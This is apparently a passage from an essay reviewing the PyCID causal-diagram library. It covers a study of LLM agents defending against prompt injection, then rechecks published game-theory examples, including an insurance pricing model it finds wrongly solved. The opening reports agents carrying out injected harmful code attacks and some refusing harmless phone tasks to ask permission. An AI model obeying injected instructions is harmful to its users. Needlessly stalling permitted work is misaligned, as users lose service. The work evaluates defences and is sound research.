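| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The diagrams helped, but GPT-4o still carried out 42% of the harmful code attacks successfully. The hidden instructions also misled Gemini and Qwen into adding incorrect nodes when they updated their diagrams. With the diagrams, each action on the phone tasks cost about 2.7 cents, roughly three times as much as with the safety prompt. In some cases the agents also completed fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages. All four models date from 2024, so the results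 may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

The causal structure probably did not produce the improvement. The language model can call functions to add, update, check and submit parts of a diagram, but not to enter probabilities or payoffs, find a policy or test for incentives. PyCID therefore mainly stores text. When Hahm and colleagues switched off the updates, GPT-4o's refusal rate on the phone tasks fell from 80% to 37%. The prompt for each update asks the model to describe any risks in what it has just seen, and this extra review may explain most of the gain. Isolating the effect of the arrows would require giving another agent the same updated list of risks without a graph.

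One of the published diagrams shows how little the structure contributes. In its example, a user asks the agent to forward the latest message to John, and the message contains a verification code. The diagram has five nodes, starting with the instruction, which leads to a decision about which message to send and then to a decision about how to send it. The second decision has arrows to two utility nodes, successful forwarding and privacy violation. Once the agent has made that decision, no other node carries information about either payoff, so the diagram, taken literally, implies that the agent can ignore which message it is forwarding.

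The diagram needs a chance node for whether the message is sensitive, with arrows to the second decision and to privacy violation. Suppose that 20% of messages are sensitive, forwarding has a utility of 1, asking the user first has a utility of 0.5, and forwarding a sensitive message subtracts 10 from the utility. An agent that does not check the message should always ask, for an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that checks should ask only about sensitive messages, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The value of checking is therefore 0.4, which PyCID's `quantitative_voi` could compute for the agent or its developers.

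Language models can also help with the programming around a solver. Terho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to help design the random probabilities for their solver benchmarks and to sort the results, though their work is not about safety.

### Do such small diagrams need a program?

Most published diagrams are small enough to analyse on paper. The mouse example has three variables, as does the example that Everitt and colleagues use to explain counterfactuals, where posts affect a user's opinion and both affect clicks. The extended grade predictor has seven nodes. Tracing the paths in such a graph takes a minute or two. A proof such as the one in *MONA* covers infinitely many graphs. Some numerical examples can also be solved by hand. For the hiring game with a mediator, Fox and colleagues satisfied the 24 required inequalities "after some algebra".

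One argument for using a program anyway is that code catches mistakes and makes it easy to try many sets of numbers. Hammond and colleagues' model of the UK home insurance market is a good test of whether code catches mistakes, because they name no software for it and call part of the solution "a simple exercise". In the model, two insurers set prices in whole pounds. A policy costs £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. The first insurer starts with 60% of the customers and the second with 40%. At each insurer, 72% of customers are willing to switch, which costs them £38 in effort, and the rest never switch. The UK's financial regulator had proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices.

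Hammond and colleagues conclude that under the ban, the first insurer would charge £288 and the second £250. The first insurer's customers who are willing to switch would be indifferent between staying and switching. If they stay, the second insurer earns 0.4 × £44 = £17.60 per customer in the market, but it could raise its price to £295 without losing anyone and earn 0.4 × £89 = £35.60. If they switch, the first insurer keeps only 16.8% of the market and earns 0.168 × £82 = £13.78, but it could keep all its customers by charging £287 and earn 0.6 × £81 = £48.60. In either case one insurer would want to change its price, so these prices are not an equilibrium. No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either.

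Their figures for the market before the ban have a similar problem. Existing customers pay £244 and new ones pay £206, so customers who are willing to switch are again indifferent between staying and switching. Hammond and colleagues average over four outcomes, in which 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch, and find that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points. But an insurer losing these customers at £244 could keep them by charging £243, which would raise its profit per existing customer from 0.28 × £38 = £10.64 to £37. Only the outcome with no switching is an equilibrium, so the ban cannot reduce switching.

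A user could use PyCID to find both mistakes by entering a handful of prices, adding the proposed decision rules, and forcing one insurer's price to each alternative with `expected_utility`. Hammond and colleagues stress that their model is highly simplified, but the errors are in the solution, not the simplifications. Mishra and colleagues' commitment example contains a similar but smaller error, a wrong payoff in a game with only four outcomes. Experts on causal games made these errors, so a hand calculation is clearly not safe just because the game is small.

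The second claim, about trying many sets of numbers, holds up in Ashurst and colleagues' study, which used 2,000 random models, too many to solve on paper. Varying the numbers can also matter for a single small model. In the hiring test example, raising the statisticians' pass rate from 49% to 50.5% makes it optimal to pass everyone, and the introduced variation drops from 0.588 to −0.003. Someone who worked out only the original numbers could easily miss how fragile the result is, but a loop over pass rates would reveal it.

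Software helps only if someone runs the relevant check. Hahm and colleagues' checking function would accept the diagram of the forwarded message, because the diagram has no cycles or disconnected parts. Testing the same graph for requisite observations would have shown that the choice of message did not affect privacy.
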